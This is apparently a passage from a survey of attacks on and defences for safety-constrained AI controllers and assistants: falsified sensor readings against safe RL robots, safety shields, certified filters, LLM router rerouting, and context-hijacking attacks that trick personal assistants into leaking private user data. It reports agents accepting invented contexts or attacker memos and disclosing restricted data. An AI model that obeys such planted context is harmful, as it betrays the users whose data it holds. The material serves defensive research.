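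Here the perceived state serves as the context. In one task, a robot earns reward for running fast along a corridor, but it must stay inside the corridor and under a speed limit. It can move freely while it is slow and near the middle, but has to hold back as it approaches the limit. If its sensor readings understate its speed, it will accelerate, as it learned to do at low speeds, and exceed the unchanged limit. This is a permissive error, even though no separate classifier labels the context.

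In the other task, the robot earns reward for following a circle but must stay inside a region narrower than the circle.

### Why the best policy leaves no margin

In both tasks, a robot could earn more reward by breaking the limit. Liu and colleagues call a policy "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best policy that respects the limit, so every tempting policy breaks the limit.

It follows that the best permitted policy uses up its whole cost allowance. Suppose the limit is 5 and someone claims that the best permitted policy has a cost of 3 and a reward of 100. A tempting policy has a cost of 13 and a reward of 150. An agent could follow the tempting policy in one episode out of five, chosen at random, and the other policy in the rest:

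cost: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 13 = 5

reward: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 150 = 110

This mixture respects the limit and earns more than 100, so the first policy was not the best. The same argument works for any policy with a cost below the limit, if the agent can choose at random between policies at the start of an episode. An optimal agent therefore has no margin below the limit, so any attack that raises its expected cost will break the constraint.

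Real training doesn't find the exact optimum. The agents that Liu and colleagues trained had average costs between 0 and 4.55 without an attack, against a limit of 5. Even those well below the limit were vulnerable, probably because a low cost doesn't imply a safe distance from danger. A robot that always runs just below the speed limit incurs no cost, but a slight error in its speed reading can push it over.

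### Attacks that raise cost and attacks that raise reward

Earlier attacks on reinforcement learning mostly tried to reduce the agent's reward. Such attacks can fail to make an agent unsafe, because an agent that performs badly may also stay away from danger. In the corridor, one of these attacks reduced the simulated car's reward from 561 to 497 but caused no safety violations.

Liu and colleagues proposed two other attacks, both of which assume that the attacker knows the policy and can estimate future reward and cost. One chooses false readings that maximise expected cost, and the other chooses false readings that maximise expected reward. If the second attack raises an optimal agent's reward above the highest level possible within the cost limit, the agent must be breaking that limit, and its behaviour has become that of a tempting policy.

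Both attacks raised the car's average cost in the corridor from 0.16 to 184, in episodes of 200 steps. Its reward also rose, from 561 to 625, so an operator who monitored only the reward would have thought the car was improving. For a four-legged robot in the corridor, the reward-raising attack led to a cost of 121, compared with 66 for the cost-raising attack.

The reward-raising attack increased the reward in four of the six combinations of robot and task, but it was less well hidden in the other two. In the circle task, it cut the car's reward from 447 to 296 and the drone's from 707 to 122. The theory guarantees a hidden attack only if the permitted changes are large enough to raise the reward above the optimum, and in those two cases they evidently were not.

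Liu and colleagues also derived a counterpart of the linear bound. If the attacker falsifies a single reading, the expected cost rises by at most

2Lε(p_s C + γC/(1 − γ))

where L measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with the reading, p_s is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state on the next step, C is the maximum cost of one step, and γ makes later costs count for less. With L = 1, ε = 0.05, C = 1 and the value of γ used in the experiments, 0.995, the bound is about 20, or four times the cost limit. It is therefore too loose to guarantee safety, but it suggests two remedies: a policy that responds less sharply to its readings, and one that keeps further away from danger.

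### How well adversarial training worked

In adversarial training, an agent practises with falsified readings. The designer updates the attack as the agent learns and gradually increases ε, because a strong attack at the start could prevent the agent from learning anything. The table compares ordinary agents with agents that practised against the reward-raising attack. The last column shows how much the training reduced reward when there was no attack.

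| Robot and task | Ordinary agent: cost under cost-raising / reward-raising attack | Trained agent: cost under the same attacks | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, corridor | 184.0 / 184.1 | 0.02 / 0.04 | 11% |
| Drone, corridor | 79.0 / 78.8 | 3.6 / 6.6 | 35% |
| Four-legged robot, corridor | 65.6 / 120.7 | 1.0 / 1.6 | 15% |
| Car, circle | 38.6 / 89.2 | 2.2 / 1.7 | 39% |
| Drone, circle | 24.1 / 20.0 | 6.8 / 2.4 | 49% |
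| Four-legged robot, circle | 67.4 / 80.6 | 5.7 / 3.0 | 34% |

These are large improvements, but three of the six trained agents still exceeded the limit of 5 under one of the attacks, and the drone on the circle lost half its reward. Training with random noise did not help the car in the corridor, which still had a cost of 184.

In theory, an agent that stays within the limit under the worst cost-raising attack is safe under every attack of the same size, but the designer can only approximate the worst attack. An older method that tries to change the agent's actions as much as possible gave the trained drone on the circle a cost of 12.3, more than either attack in the table. Adversarial training therefore does not provide a robustness certificate, which is a proof that no change up to a given size can alter a decision.

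*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks whose changes to sensor readings are linked from one step to the next and can grow over time. A simulated ball trained against the earlier cost-raising attack had a cost of 4.6 under that attack in the corridor, but 29.3 under the linked one. On the circle, its cost rose from 8.6 to 25.3. The linked attack made little difference for a simulated car. The paper's own training method reduced the ball's costs under the linked attack to 1.6 in the corridor and 3.8 on the circle, but it did worse than the older method against the original cost-raising attack in all four tasks.

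### An attacker who has only recordings of safe behaviour

The attacks of Liu and colleagues require inside knowledge of the agent, which a manufacturer might hope to keep secret. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker without that knowledge. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of a controller behaving safely and a matching environment to practise in, but does not know the controller's program or safety rules and cannot test inputs on it before the attack. During the attack, the attacker can read every observation and change each part of it by up to ε before it reaches the controller.

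The recordings help the attacker because they show what a safe controller avoids. He uses them and his own practice to build a stand-in for the controller and to estimate which situations the controller tries to avoid. He then relies on the same changes misleading both the stand-in and the real controller.

Fan and colleagues tested this in five simulated tasks. Four used the same kinds of corridor and circle as before, with episodes of at most 300 steps. The fifth was a road-driving task with a speed limit and episodes of up to 1,001 steps. The table shows the average number of rule-breaking steps per episode under the largest changes to the readings reported for each task. The sizes of these changes can't be compared between tasks because the readings have different units.

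| Task | Largest change, ε | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, corridor | 0.20 | 0.10 | 256.6 |
| Drone, corridor | 0.20 | 0.00 | 256.1 |
| Car, circle | 0.20 | 1.14 | 124.8 |
| Drone, circle | 0.05 | 0.16 | 54.8 |
| Road driving | 0.007 | 0.01 | 11.9 |

The two corridor robots broke the rules in at least 85% of their steps. In the driving task, violations took up little more than 1% of a full-length episode, but the reward hardly changed, so the speeding would have been easy to miss.

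The total number of violations can also mislead. When the attacker could make larger changes to the circling drone's readings, the share of steps with a violation rose from 9% to 26%. But the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%, so the total eventually fell. Measuring only violations per episode would have made the stronger attack look less dangerous.

The attack did more damage than random noise in 12 of 15 combinations of task and ε. The three exceptions were all in the corridor tasks with smaller changes. Random noise alone caused an average of 129 violations per episode for the drone in the corridor at ε = 0.10. The floor-mat example, where noise almost never changes the label, is therefore a poor guide to how noise affects a controller that makes hundreds of decisions close to a limit.

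Keeping a controller's own recordings secret would not be enough to stop this attacker. Fan and colleagues repeated the attack with recordings of a different controller for the same task, and the median damage was about the same. They did not test recordings from a different task or from a robot that moves differently.

Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, typically after about 93 of the planned 300 steps. It stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack and all 5 runs with random noise. The average violation score was 65% of the maximum, compared with 9% without an attack, but after the robot left the track, every step it could no longer drive counted as a violation. The attacker altered the data that the robot's software had extracted from the camera image, so the attack assumes that the attacker has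 already broken into the system. Fan and colleagues did not try to deceive the camera itself.

Adversarial training gave inconsistent protection. At ε = 0.10, agents trained against the cost-raising attack had 65 violations per episode with the car on the circle, compared with 97 for ordinary agents. With the drone in the corridor, they had 108, compared with 66 for ordinary agents, so the training seems to have increased violations there. Liu and colleagues, who released these agents, used changes of at most 0.05 for cars and 0.025 for drones in their published experiments. The agents may have failed partly because 0.10 was larger than any change they had been trained on.

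The best result came from training that penalises an agent for responding differently to true and falsified readings. One version reduced violations from 97 to 0.8 for the car on the circle and from 66 to 0 for the drone in the corridor, though it also halved the drone's reward. This supports the idea that a policy should respond less sharply to its readings. But in Liu and colleagues' own tests, the same kind of training left the car on the circle with 91 violations under the attack designed to increase them. Fan and colleagues tested only one trained agent for each defence and task, so it is too early to say which method is better.

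A safety margin also helped. Some cars trained with a different algorithm drove more slowly in the corridor, earning rewards of 721 to 794 instead of 853. They had no violations for changes up to 0.10, and 29 to 68 at 0.20, compared with 257 for the faster car. Their rewards were about 7% to 15% lower, which seems worthwhile for that much protection.

Another option was to degrade the recordings before releasing them, for example by adding noise. This usually weakened the attack on the circling drone but often made the attack on the corridor drone several times more damaging.

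All these attackers could alter every reading the controller used. If a trusted speedometer cut the power whenever a robot exceeded the speed limit, the robot could not speed for long, but it could still leave the track.

### The same weakness in text

Classifiers that read text have a similar weakness. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) studied routers, which classify each query to decide whether a cheap or an expensive language model should answer it. On four open routers, adding the same text to different queries moved 73% to 100% of those meant for the cheap model to the expensive one. Text prepared on the open routers moved about 79% to 91% of such queries on one commercial router and 15% to 21% on another.

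That attack mainly wastes money, but diverting requests to the cheaper model can produce a permissive error, because that model may have weaker safeguards. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, sent harmful requests through four routers. On the most vulnerable one, the strongest attack diverted 92% of the requests meant for the stronger model and raised the share that received a harmful answer from 43% to 73%. On the other three, no attack diverted more than 45%. Their detector caught all the existing attacks they tried and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal queries. However, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) points out that researchers have not tested such detectors against attackers who adapt to them.

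## An aircraft controller that allows only what is safe in every plausible state

The classifiers described so far commit the agent to one reading of its situation, even when another is nearly as likely. A more cautious design keeps every plausible reading and allows only actions that are safe under all of them. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield of this kind for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A neural network uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the centreline and its heading. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The plane's position is the context, because it determines which of these moves are safe.

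### How calibration produces a set of states

The set of plausible states comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any classifier. The designer sets aside labelled examples that the network did not see in training and uses them to measure how wrong the network tends to be. With 99 taxiway images and a permitted error rate, α, of 10%, the steps are:

1. For each image, compute the score 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the true state. A high score means that the network thought the truth unlikely.
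2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest as the threshold, q. The general rule, which Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) give in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, is to take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
4. For a new image, compute 1 − p for every possible state and keep each state that scores q or less.

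Suppose q is 0.85 and, for a new image, the network assigns probabilities of 0.70 to "left of the centreline", 0.20 to "on it" and 0.10 to "right of it". The scores are 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90, so the set is {left, on}.

The method works because the true state of the new image also has a score, which makes 100 scores in all. If the new image is no different in kind from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The chance that it takes one of the first 90 is 90%, and in those cases the true state is in the set. In general,

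P(true state is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

This holds however bad the network is. A bad network just produces larger sets.

Like ordinary accuracy, however, the 90% is an average over all images, so it can hold even if the system misses every one of the rare emergencies. The designer could calibrate on emergencies alone, but n examples cannot guarantee an error rate below 1/(n + 1), so a 99% guarantee would require at least 99 recorded emergencies.

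### The intersection rule and its guarantees

The shield also needs to know which actions are safe in each state. Scarbro and colleagues work this out in advance from a model of how the plane moves. Let r(s, a) be the probability that the plane leaves the taxiway or turns too far within a fixed number of steps, if it takes action a in state s and afterwards acts as safely as possible. The actions allowed in state s are those with r(s, a) ≤ λ, where λ is the risk the designer accepts. When the set contains several states, the shield allows only the actions that are allowed in every one of them:

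A(C) = ⋂ A(s), over all states s in the set C

If the plane may go straight or right when left of the centreline, and may do anything when on it, the controller allows only straight or right when the set of plausible states is {left, on}.

An attacker who adds false states to the set of plausible states can make the shield block more actions, but cannot make it allow new ones. To make it allow a dangerous action, the attacker must exclude the true state from the set.

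Scarbro and colleagues would like to guarantee that, for any action a that the shield allows in the true state s,

P[r(s, a) ≤ λ] ≥ 1 − α

This guarantee is local, because it concerns one action at a time, and optimistic, because r is based on the assumption that the plane will perceive its state perfectly from the next step onwards. The guarantee would follow directly if the calibration images came from the same distribution as the images the plane encounters in use, but a shield changes where the plane goes and therefore what it sees. The paper's abstract mentions run-time safety guarantees, but the paper leaves this one to future work.

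The paper does prove a global guarantee, which covers a whole run, but only for a plane that always knows its true state. If the plane starts in a state with at least one allowed action and never reaches a safe state with none, the probability of an unsafe state within m steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)^m

With λ = 0.1, this bound is 41% for 5 steps and 96% for 30, which is hardly any assurance. No better bound holds for every system, because Scarbro and colleagues give an example that reaches this one.

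### How often the plane failed or got stuck

The case study used a small simulated wheeled robot in place of an aircraft. Scarbro and colleagues collected 5,500 camera images, kept 15% of them for calibration and divided the robot's position into 15 states by combining five distance ranges with three angle ranges. They assumed that each steering command had a 10% chance of producing a different movement. A model checker then calculated how likely the robot was to fail, get stuck or complete runs of up to 30 steps.

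The experiments compared sets meant to contain the true state 95%, 99% and 99.5% of the time. Higher confidence made failures rarer, but it also made the sets larger, so the plane more often had no allowed action. The plane completed more runs at 95% than with a shield that used only the network's single best guess, but it completed fewer at the higher levels because it was very likely to run out of allowed actions.

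In the taxiway model, a plane at the far left that points left must turn right, or it will leave the taxiway. A plane in the same place that already points right must not turn right, because it would turn too far. If both states are plausible, no action is safe in both, so none remains. Older shields avoided this by comparing each action with the safest one available. This always leaves at least one action, but that action may be dangerous.

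### Using the history of observations

The conformal shield treats each image in isolation. But if the plane was on the centreline a moment ago, an image that places it at the edge is probably misleading. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, April 2026) presents a shield that accounts for this by maintaining a belief, which is a probability for every state given all the readings and actions so far. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard model of an agent that must act on such beliefs because it cannot observe its state directly.

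The shield updates its belief using the rate at which each state produces each reading. Scarbro and Mangal estimate these rates from limited data, so they use an interval for each rate instead of a single number. This gives a range of beliefs. The shield allows an action only if, under every belief in the range, the probability that the action is safe in the true state is at least β.

They illustrate the update with two states. Suppose the belief in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6, and a reading arrives that state 1 produces with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 and state 2 with a probability of 0.2 to 0.4. The lowest new belief in state 1 is

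(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and the highest is about 0.87. An action that is safe only in state 1 would be allowed with β = 0.5 but not with β = 0.6.

Unlike the 2025 bound, the guarantee for this shield covers imperfect perception. At a confidence level the designer chooses, the plane stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H, where γ is the lowest probability that an action on the safe list for the true state keeps the plane safe for one step. The guarantee assumes that the model of the plane's movements is exact. With β = 0.95, γ = 1 and 20 steps, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is only 36%. In tests with perception data from a real taxiing system, 66% of runs avoided failure.

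Scarbro and Mangal also reran the conformal shield with its original perception data, but with their own controller and 20-step runs. The "single belief" shield in the table uses history but does not account for the uncertainty in the estimated rates.

| Shield | Failed | Got stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% confidence | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal, 95% confidence | 75% | 0% | 25% |
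| Single belief, β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |
| Interval beliefs, β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |

The figures for the two history-based shields are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. None of the four looks fit for use with this perception system. The conformal shield achieved the lowest failure rate mostly by halting the plane. Using history gave a better compromise between failures and halts but did not solve the problem. Which compromise is best depends on how much harm stopping does, and a plane that halts on a taxiway and alerts a human operator has usually done none.

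Interval beliefs are also slow to compute. On the 16-state version of the taxiway, a decision took about 83 milliseconds, compared with about 0.01 milliseconds for a single belief. The method was impractical for two other tasks, with 82 and 344 states.

Scarbro and Mangal also tested an adversary that could choose the worst error rates within the estimated intervals. The failure rate rose from 32% to 39% for the interval shield and from 12.5% to 15.5% for the conformal one. A real attacker could cause error rates outside those intervals. Using past readings should help against a single false one, but a consistent series of false readings can mislead the agent. In the two-state example, if the state does not change and the same reading arrives six times in a row, even the lowest belief in state 1 rises above 0.95. An attacker who can produce that reading at will can make the shield almost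 certain of state 1 when the true state is 2.

### When the care robot cannot rule out an emergency

Suppose the care robot applies the intersection rule outside a resident's door. If its set is {routine, emergency}, it may do only what both constraint sets allow:

| Action | Routine | Emergency | Either is plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask and wait for an answer | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
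| Enter at once and call the staff | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Call the staff and wait outside | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

No action is permitted in every plausible state, and unlike the plane, the robot cannot safely stop. If the resident has had a stroke, standing still in the corridor breaks the duty to go in. If the rules were only prohibitions, the robot could usually obey them by doing nothing, but an emergency creates duties to act, and one of them requires what the routine rules forbid.

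The designer can sometimes remove the conflict by rewriting a rule. If the emergency rule required only that the robot summon help at once, the robot could call the staff and wait outside whenever it was unsure, because both contexts would allow this. Rescue would then be slower in real emergencies.

Telling the robot to use the strictest rules when in doubt has a clear meaning only if one constraint set allows only some of the actions that the other allows. The intersection rule then selects the stricter set automatically. But the routine and emergency rules each allow something that the other forbids, so neither is stricter, and the designer would have to decide which mistake is worse. If the designer decides that a delayed rescue is worse, the robot will enter whenever it cannot rule out an emergency. A thief would then only have to make an emergency plausible, which is easier than making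 the robot believe in one.

### Why an attacker breaks the guarantee

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Under this assumption, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. An attacker, however, chooses the new example for its score. If he can always push the true state's score above the threshold, the set will exclude the true state in every attack instead of in one case out of ten.

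An attacker may also be able to tamper with the calibration examples. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, tested this on a ten-label image classifier whose prediction sets were meant to contain the true label 90% of the time. Changing the label of the single most damaging calibration example lowered the actual share from 89.7% to 87.2%, and changing two lowered it to 85.9%. A more cautious threshold restored it to 90% but increased the average set from 1.41 labels to about 1.6. Protecting against a few false labels therefore makes the sets only slightly larger, at least for an easy task, but the designer has to decide in advance how many false labels to allow for.

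*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) suggests defending against attacks on new inputs by attacking the calibration examples too. If the calibration and test examples undergo the same attack at the same strength, they are exchangeable again. In the paper's image experiments, a suitable calibration attack kept coverage between 88% and 92% over a range of attack strengths. But Qian and Xing used the same fast, one-step method for calibration and testing, so the results are little evidence of how the defense would perform against an attacker with a better method.

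### Sets that allow for bounded changes

The guarantee of robust conformal prediction holds whatever method the attacker uses, as long as he moves the input by no more than a limit, ε. Suppose no change within this limit can alter any state's score by more than D. On the unaltered input, the true state scores q or less at least 90% of the time. On the altered input, it therefore scores q + D or less at least as often, so the designer restores the guarantee by raising the threshold for keeping a state from q to q + D.

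In the taxiway example, q was 0.85 and "right of the centreline" scored 0.90. With D = 0.06, the threshold rises to 0.91, so the set grows to {left, on, right}. If the plane may not steer right when it is on the right, it can now only go straight. Protection against attack therefore makes the plane more likely to get stuck.

The hard part is finding a value of D that is small but certain to be large enough. Massena and colleagues use Lipschitz-bounded networks, whose outputs can change by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. They tested their method with ε = 0.02 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels. The robust sets contained 111 labels on average and included the true one 97.4% of the time, against a target of 90%. The strongest competing method, from Zargarbashi and colleagues, returned all 1,000 labels for every image, so its sets always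 included the true label but ruled nothing out.

An intersection rule would allow little even with 111 labels, if those labels had different constraints. The attacks covered were also tiny. Their size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input values, so altering 100 floor-mat readings by 0.05 each is a change of 0.5. Mats and photographs are not directly comparable, but an attacker who changes many values at once soon exceeds a limit of 0.02.

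Massena and colleagues also studied the less demanding option of keeping the ordinary small sets and calculating how often an attack could make them leave out the true answer. They found a subtle error in earlier calculations of this kind, including one by Zargarbashi and colleagues, and corrected it by using separate test examples. The error did not affect the robust sets.

### Randomised smoothing and its certificates

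Randomised smoothing limits how much a classifier responds to small changes in its input, and it doesn't need a special kind of network. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and classifies them all. Each label's score is the share of copies that receive it. Two inputs close together produce much the same noisy copies, so their scores cannot differ much, whatever the classifier does with any single copy.

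If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the copies receives the label "unsafe", a change of size ε cannot reduce that share below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Suppose p = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.5. The share cannot fall below Φ(1.28 − 1), or about 61%. A filter that flags an input when more than half the copies look unsafe will still flag this one, and the calculation is a certificate that no attack of that size can prevent it. In practice the system estimates p from a finite number of copies, so it has to allow for sampling error.

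In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended this to safety filters that judge text and an image together. A caption and a picture can each be harmless while their combination is hateful, so the filter has to check them together. The certificate must also cover changes to both at once. If the worst permitted change to the text lowers a score of 0.9 by 0.3, and the worst permitted change to the image does the same, each alone leaves 0.6, but both together could leave 0.3. Delattre and colleagues calculate the worst combined effect of changing up to d tokens (words or parts of words) and moving the image by up to ε. Their certificates apply to "unsafe" verdicts, showing that an input the filter flags will stay flagged under any change within those limits.

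These certificates lower ordinary accuracy, partly because the noise can destroy information the classifier needs. Delattre and colleagues instead tried keeping random parts of the text and the image, chosen independently. On memes whose text and image are harmful only in combination, this method could not certify any examples, however much of the input it kept.

The threshold for flagging also matters. For changes to the image alone, the certificate covers sizes up to

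σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

where τ is the share of "unsafe" copies above which the filter flags an input. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.1 doubles this limit from 0.64 to 1.28. Delattre and colleagues choose low thresholds for this reason. But a harmless post with 15% of its noisy copies labelled "unsafe" passes the filter at τ = 0.5 and not at τ = 0.1, so the larger certificate comes with more false alarms.

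A certificate also guarantees only that the verdict is stable. If the filter wrongly flags a harmless post, a certificate can show that it will keep flagging it.

### Why a fluent false statement lies outside these bounds

Robust sets and certificates both assume that the attacker takes a genuine input and alters it by a limited amount, without changing the right answer. That assumption doesn't fit a visitor who falsely tells the care robot that a resident has collapsed, because the visitor invents the report rather than altering a genuine one.

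His statement may add a dozen words or more. The designer could raise the limit on changed tokens to cover this, but if no rewrite of a dozen words can change the classifier's output, the classifier can use almost none of what people tell it.

Small limits are also a problem, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a report. "She is now breathing" and "she is not breathing" differ by a single word and call for different constraints. If a certificate covers one-word changes to either sentence, the classifier must give both the same label and be wrong about one of them. A small change to a statement about the situation should often alter the verdict, unlike a change to an image that is too small to see, which never should.

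Most importantly, the visitor can use exactly the words that an honest visitor would use after finding someone on the floor, so there may be no genuine input that he has altered. The robot then has the same observation, x, in both cases, but the true context, c*, is an emergency in one and routine in the other. Since f(x) is a single label, it is wrong in one of the two cases, however accurate or robust the classifier is. A conformal set could include both labels, but the rules in the table would then permit the robot no action. To tell the cases apart, the robot needs evidence that the visitor doesn't control, such as a reading from a sensor inside the room.

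## A third party who misdescribes the conversation to a personal assistant

Someone who lies to a personal assistant may only want information from it, whereas a visitor who lies to a care robot usually wants it to do something. Personal assistants book tables, fill in forms and answer email, so they hold their users' private information and have to share some of it. What an assistant may share depends on whom it is talking to and why, and often its only evidence of either is what the other party says.

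### Privacy as appropriate flow

A clinic arranging an appointment may need to know what medication a patient takes. A restaurant taking a reservation does not, though it may need to know about a nut allergy. No fixed label on the medication would serve both cases, because marking it secret would keep it from the clinic and marking it public would make it available to the restaurant.

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed a theory of contextual integrity that accounts for such cases. Information flows have contextual integrity when they fit the norms of their context. Some of these norms concern what people may reveal. In medicine, for example, it is appropriate to discuss one's physical condition but not one's salary (Zimmer, 2005, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*). Other norms concern who may pass the information on. As Bit by Bit's *6.6.3 Privacy*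 points out, many people would not mind if their doctor shared their records with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold the records to a marketing company.

The theory describes a flow of information by its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", the terms on which the information passes, such as consent or confidentiality. If a restaurant instead of a clinic asks about medication and the assistant answers, only the receiver has changed, but the flow is no longer appropriate. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, an article critical of the theory, accepts that the theory may now be the dominant account of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science.

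The theory also implies that an attacker can get the medication information by making the assistant believe it is in a context where sharing that information is normal. He does not need to convince the assistant that privacy is unimportant.

### Context hijacking

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) named this attack context hijacking and measured how well it works. In its threat model, the user gives the assistant a task, such as booking a table, and the assistant then answers a question from a third party, the attacker. The attacker knows what kinds of facts the assistant holds but not the facts themselves. He also knows the assistant's design, instructions and task, but he can't change them or see the model's weights. He may ask only one question.

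A "context-preserving" attacker asks for a private fact, while a "context-hijacking" attacker also gives a false account of the situation. In one example, the attacker told an assistant booking a restaurant table that aliens were invading while asking for private information. In one recorded answer, the assistant accepted the story and reasoned that revealing the user's age was a small concession for the sake of the Earth. In another, it recognised a likely scam.

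Bagdasarian and colleagues argue that this attack is harder to prevent than an attempt to extract information a model must never reveal, such as bomb-making instructions. A model can learn to refuse such requests in every context, but an assistant that never revealed its user's medication would be useless for booking a doctor's appointment.

The language model Gemini Ultra wrote the 20 fictitious user profiles used in the experiments. Each had 26 fields, including name, allergies, religious beliefs and favourite food. Of the eight tasks, three concerned health, two scheduling, and three were requests for recommendations. Each assistant also received a privacy directive, a short statement of how willing it should be to share information. The default directive was to share what was necessary to achieve the goal.

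Gemini Ultra then labeled each field as appropriate or inappropriate to share in each task, and the researchers checked the 208 labels by hand. Twenty of the 26 fields were appropriate in at least one task, and none was appropriate in all eight. A few labels look odd. For example, holiday preferences were labeled appropriate for a job interview, on the grounds that an employer might need them to plan shifts.

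The privacy score is the share of questions about private facts for which the assistant withheld the fact. The utility score is the share of questions about facts appropriate to share that it answered correctly. In the main tests, the assistant chose among the true fact, two false ones and a refusal. The table shows privacy scores for an ordinary assistant and the redesigned one, AirGapAgent.

| Model | Ordinary, plain question | Ordinary, false context | AirGapAgent, false context |
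|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% | 45.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 95.7% | 37.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 31.4% | 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | 88.9% | 34.8% | 90.9% |

A single misleading question cut Gemini Ultra's protection of private data by more than half on an easier subset of 20 fields and six tasks. On the full set, the ordinary Gemini Ultra assistant's protection rate fell from 88.5% to 33.1%.

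The false contexts also made the ordinary assistants more useful by the study's measure. GPT-4 had refused to share some appropriate facts, and its utility rose from 79.6% to 100% under attack. The attack made the assistants more willing to share everything, so they withheld fewer appropriate facts but shared many more inappropriate ones.

### Fixing the context before the third party speaks

AirGapAgent separates the decision about what to share from the conversation. It works as follows:

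1. The user states the task, for example to book a table at a certain restaurant. The third party has not yet said anything.
2. A language model called the minimiser reads the task, the privacy directive and the user's profile. It goes through the fields and decides whether the task calls for each one.
3. The minimiser copies the approved fields into a reduced profile.
4. Another language model talks to the third party. It sees the task, the questions and the reduced profile, but not the full one.
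5. If the third party asks for something outside the reduced profile, the system can put the request to the user, who may approve it.

Let t be the task, q the third party's question and U the full profile. An ordinary assistant computes its answer as A(q, t, U), while AirGapAgent computes

A(q, t, M(t, U))

where M is the minimiser. Since q is not an input to M, nothing the third party writes can change which facts M selects. The model that does the talking may still believe in the alien invasion, but it cannot look up an age that is not in its profile. The name comes from the air gap in computer security, which is the physical separation of a computer from other networks.

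The design reduced Gemini Ultra's utility on plain questions from 98.9% to 88.7%. The loss was about four percentage points for Mistral Large and less than one point for GPT-4.

The privacy scores combine a firm protection with a weaker one. On the full set, the minimiser removed 90% of the private facts, so no conversation could retrieve them. The other 10% stayed in the reduced profile, protected only by the judgement of the model holding the conversation, and a false context had easily defeated that judgement in the ordinary assistants. The combined score under attack was 93.2%.

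The score was only 84.2% when the assistant had to answer in its own words, but that test counted anything except a refusal as a failure, including invented answers. For instance, the score for pets was 30%, even though the minimiser always removed information about pets when it was private. Some guesses can still do harm, since an email address often contains a name, which may suggest a gender.

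The defence also depends on how clearly the user describes the task. When the minimiser was given only the general area, such as "health care" or "recommendations", the share of private facts it removed fell from 90% to 57%. The privacy score on questions that involved no attack fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) includes working out what a task described in ordinary language requires among the unsolved problems of limiting what data agents can access.

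The benchmark also favoured the defence. Whether a fact was appropriate to share depended only on the task, the directive and the field, so nothing the third party could truthfully say would have changed the right answer, and a perfect minimiser would have lost no utility. In real conversations, the third party may have a legitimate need that the task did not mention. Bagdasarian and colleagues give the example of a doctor who needs to know about a patient's lifestyle. The assistant is meant to pass such requests to the user, but the researchers did not test how well users decide. A user may believe the same false story that would have convinced the assistant, and approve the request.

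### Tests on newer models

The models in the AirGapAgent study are now old. Its version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023 and Mistral Large from February 2024. Later studies have tested related attacks on newer models but have not repeated the experiment.

The closest experiment is in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026). An agent drafting a product offer could see the customer's age, gender, income and occupation, but was not allowed to include any of them. A memo, representing text influenced by an attacker, claimed that these details were required. The agent included at least one of them in 20.8% of sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 75.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lowest and highest rates among the five DeepSeek and Claude models tested.

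These figures are rough because each model had only 24 sessions. Four of those had no memo, and in six the agent had not been told of any restriction. Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave no readable output in ten sessions, which were counted as having no leak. The clearest result came when the instructions spelled out the purpose of the ban and put it above any memo. Disclosures then fell to zero in 12 sessions with the DeepSeek models but still occurred in 8 of 18 with the Claude models, so written instructions are a poor substitute for removing the data.

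Newer agents also misjudge what is appropriate when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents that operate a user's email, calendar and other applications. Twelve leaked information in more than half of the scenarios, and the average was 67.9%. The scenarios targeted known weaknesses, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

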